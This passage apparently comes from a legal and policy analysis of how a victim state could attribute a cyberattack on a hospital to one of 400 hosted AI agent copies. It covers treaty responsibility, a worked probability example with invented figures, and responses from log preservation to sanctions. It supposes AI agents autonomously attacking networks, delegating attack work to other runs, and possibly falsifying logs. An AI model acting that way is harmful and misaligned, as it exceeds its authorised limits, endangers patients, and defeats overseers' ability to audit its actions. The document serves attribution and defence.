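At the command level, investigators could look for a run that assigned work to others, as MARB051 did in the Hugging Face attack. But Malik and colleagues base this test on Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which can try only people. Investigators could also look at the official who admitted the tenant, who may have known that AI agents sometimes attack computers. However, Malik and colleagues point out that an earlier war crimes tribunal refused to convict commanders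 who knew only of a risk. Article 28 sets a broader standard, but it covers only superiors and their subordinates, and the tenant's runs are not the official's subordinates.

In the Stuxnet case, a leaked document could fill the gaps, but for a tenant there may be no document to leak. The hospital's government should therefore not treat an empty result at the operational and command levels as in itself a sign that the host is hiding something.

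Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language that would reduce the need for such records. A state that authorises an autonomous cyber system would be responsible for harm the system causes within its authorisation, even if no human chose the target. To avoid responsibility, the state would have to show both that the harm fell outside the system's programmed limits and that humans had enough control over it. They measure control on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how well the state can understand, predict, override and audit the system and how much time it has to intervene. For purely civilian targets, such as hospitals, the required score is 0.98. The highest score among the eleven real operations they studied was 0.66, and a hypothetical well-governed system scored 0.91.

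Nayak and colleagues chose the weights behind these scores, but the practical effect is clear enough. A state whose own system attacked a hospital could hardly ever use the exception. A host that had merely tolerated its tenant would not need the exception, because it had authorised nothing. The rule might apply to a host that had licensed its tenant on written terms, so the treaty could encourage hosts to keep such arrangements informal. That would be bad, since a host could also use written terms to demand logs and identifiers.

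### A worked example

Suppose the hospital's government suspects one named copy among the tenant's 400. The government considers four explanations: the named copy acted alone, other copies in the tenant did it, someone ran the same weights elsewhere, or people imitated the model. All the numbers below are invented.

The top row gives the probability of each explanation before the government considers three pieces of evidence. The next three rows show how probable each piece of evidence would be if that explanation were true. Multiplying down a column gives the explanation's weight, and dividing that weight by the total of all four weights gives the explanation's new probability.

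| | Named copy alone | Other tenant copies | Same weights elsewhere | People imitating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Behaviour typical of the model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Traffic from the host's data centre | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A key held by the named copy | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight | 0.1944 | 0.0144 | 0.00135 | 0.0003 |
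| New probability | 92.4% | 6.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| New probability if the key tells nothing | 55.0% | 36.6% | 6.9% | 1.5% |

The weights add up to 0.21045, so the named copy's probability is 0.1944 ÷ 0.21045, or about 92 percent. The behaviour does not distinguish the named copy from other copies of the model, inside or outside the tenant. The traffic distinguishes the tenant from outsiders, and only the key distinguishes the named copy from the rest of the tenant.

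Suppose investigators then learn that the key had been on a shared message board for weeks, so anyone could have used it. They remove the key row, and the probability that the named copy did it falls to 55 percent. The probability that some copy in the tenant did it falls only from 99 to about 92 percent. The hospital's government would therefore keep most of its case against the tenant, even though it had lost most of its case against the copy.

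The result also depends on the starting probabilities. Assigning 30 percent to one copy among 400 needs a reason, such as a record that this copy had bought access to the hospital's network. If investigators chose that figure only because they had found the copy's key, they would be counting the key twice. Suppose they had no other reason to suspect it and divided the tenant's combined 50 percent equally among the 400 copies. With the key still counted as in the table, the probability would be about 2 percent for the named copy and 96 percent for the tenant as a whole.

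Multiplying the rows also assumes that the clues are independent within each explanation. An outsider who stole the key by breaking into the tenant's server might well have attacked from that server. If every outsider with the key also used the data centre, the named copy's probability would be 86 percent instead of 92, and the chance that the tenant was responsible would be about 93 percent.

These figures might not satisfy a court. A 92 percent probability leaves about a one in twelve chance of accusing the wrong copy, and the judges in the Corfu Channel case required inferences that left no reasonable doubt. But they had to infer only that Albania knew about the mines, not who laid them. The hospital's government could therefore have a fairly weak case against the copy and a strong one against a host state that had ignored an alarm.

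### Matching the response to the evidence

The hospital's government has options between doing nothing and punishing the host. It can start with requests that would do little harm if it is mistaken, and use the host's answers to decide whether to go further.

| Response | What a wrong accusation costs | What the host can check without revealing its tenant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preserve records | Storage and some staff time | Whether its copy of the logs is complete and safe from the tenant; it sends out only a hash |
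| Suspend one run | The run's work, while the real attacker stays free | Whether the run's files match hashes of the stolen hospital files |
| Isolate the population | Service for everyone who relies on the tenant | Whether the attacker's activity stops when outgoing traffic does |
| Inspect | Secrets about the tenant and its customers, which nobody can take back | Agreed questions, through a neutral inspector who reports only the answers |
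| Sanction the host | Harm to people in the host state, and the host's future cooperation | When it received each warning and what it did, from a dated record without the tenant's data |

A credible report that the attack may have come through the host's territory is enough to justify preserving records. The host can copy its logs on the first night, compute their hash and send it to the hospital's government. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but if the host later shares the logs, the accuser can use it to check whether anyone has changed them since the hash was computed. The accuser cannot tell from the hash whether a run had falsified the logs before then.

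The host can compare files privately in much the same way when deciding whether to suspend a run. The hospital sends hashes of its stolen records, and the host looks for matching files on the suspect's server. A match would show that the files had reached the server, although another run could have put them there. Finding no match would prove little, because changing or encrypting a file changes its hash. The hospital should not send hashes of short passwords, since the tenant could guess the passwords and check the guesses against the hashes.

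The worked example identifies a copy, but each copy handles three runs. If no evidence distinguishes the runs, a 92 percent probability for the copy means only about 31 percent for each run. The host would do better to suspend all three.

Suspending the named copy makes sense even at low confidence. Suppose that keeping a copy idle costs $1,000 a day, and that the attacker, if free, has a 10 percent chance each day of causing another $2 million in damage. Stopping the right copy then prevents an expected loss of $200,000 a day, so suspension is worthwhile if the chance that the named copy is guilty is above 0.5 percent. The evidence meets that threshold even if the copy's key was public.

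Isolating the tenant, by contrast, costs almost as much when the accusation is right as when it is wrong. At least 399 of the 400 copies may be innocent, and idling all 400 costs $400,000 a day, twice the expected damage from one attacker. That would be worthwhile only if several copies were likely to attack or the next attack would be much worse. However, an hour's isolation costs less than $17,000 and could show whether the attacker could still answer, though silence would again be weak evidence.

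These sums count everyone's losses equally, but the host pays for the idle copies, while the next hospital to be attacked is probably in another country. A host that considers only its own costs will act too late. The hospital's government could offer to share the cost of a short suspension, which would probably be cheaper than a dispute.

Inspection is reasonable when the host's private answers conflict with the evidence, or when the host has a reason to protect the tenant. The inspector needs enough access to check that the host has disclosed all its servers, but the tenant's customers have a fair interest in keeping their data out of the report. A limited set of questions could cover which runs were active during the attack, whether any held the stolen files, and who had access to the named copy's key. The inspector should examine copies of the disks made before the tenant learned of the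 visit.

Sanctions against a host state require evidence about the host itself. Suppose there is a 92 percent chance that the tenant attacked and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that the host knew in time to stop it. The chance that the host knowingly let the tenant attack is then about 55 percent. Trade restrictions on that basis would punish a country for something it may well not have done.

The law also limits the response. Denmark and France accept that a failure of due diligence can justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts by a victim state to make another state meet its obligations. France rules out using force on that ground alone. If the host had met its obligations, the countermeasures would be unlawful and the hospital's government would be responsible for them.

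If the host state flatly refused to investigate, then under Austria's view of the law, the hospital's government could rely on the attack's origin, the warning it had sent and the host's reply. It could document all three without access to any of the model's runs.
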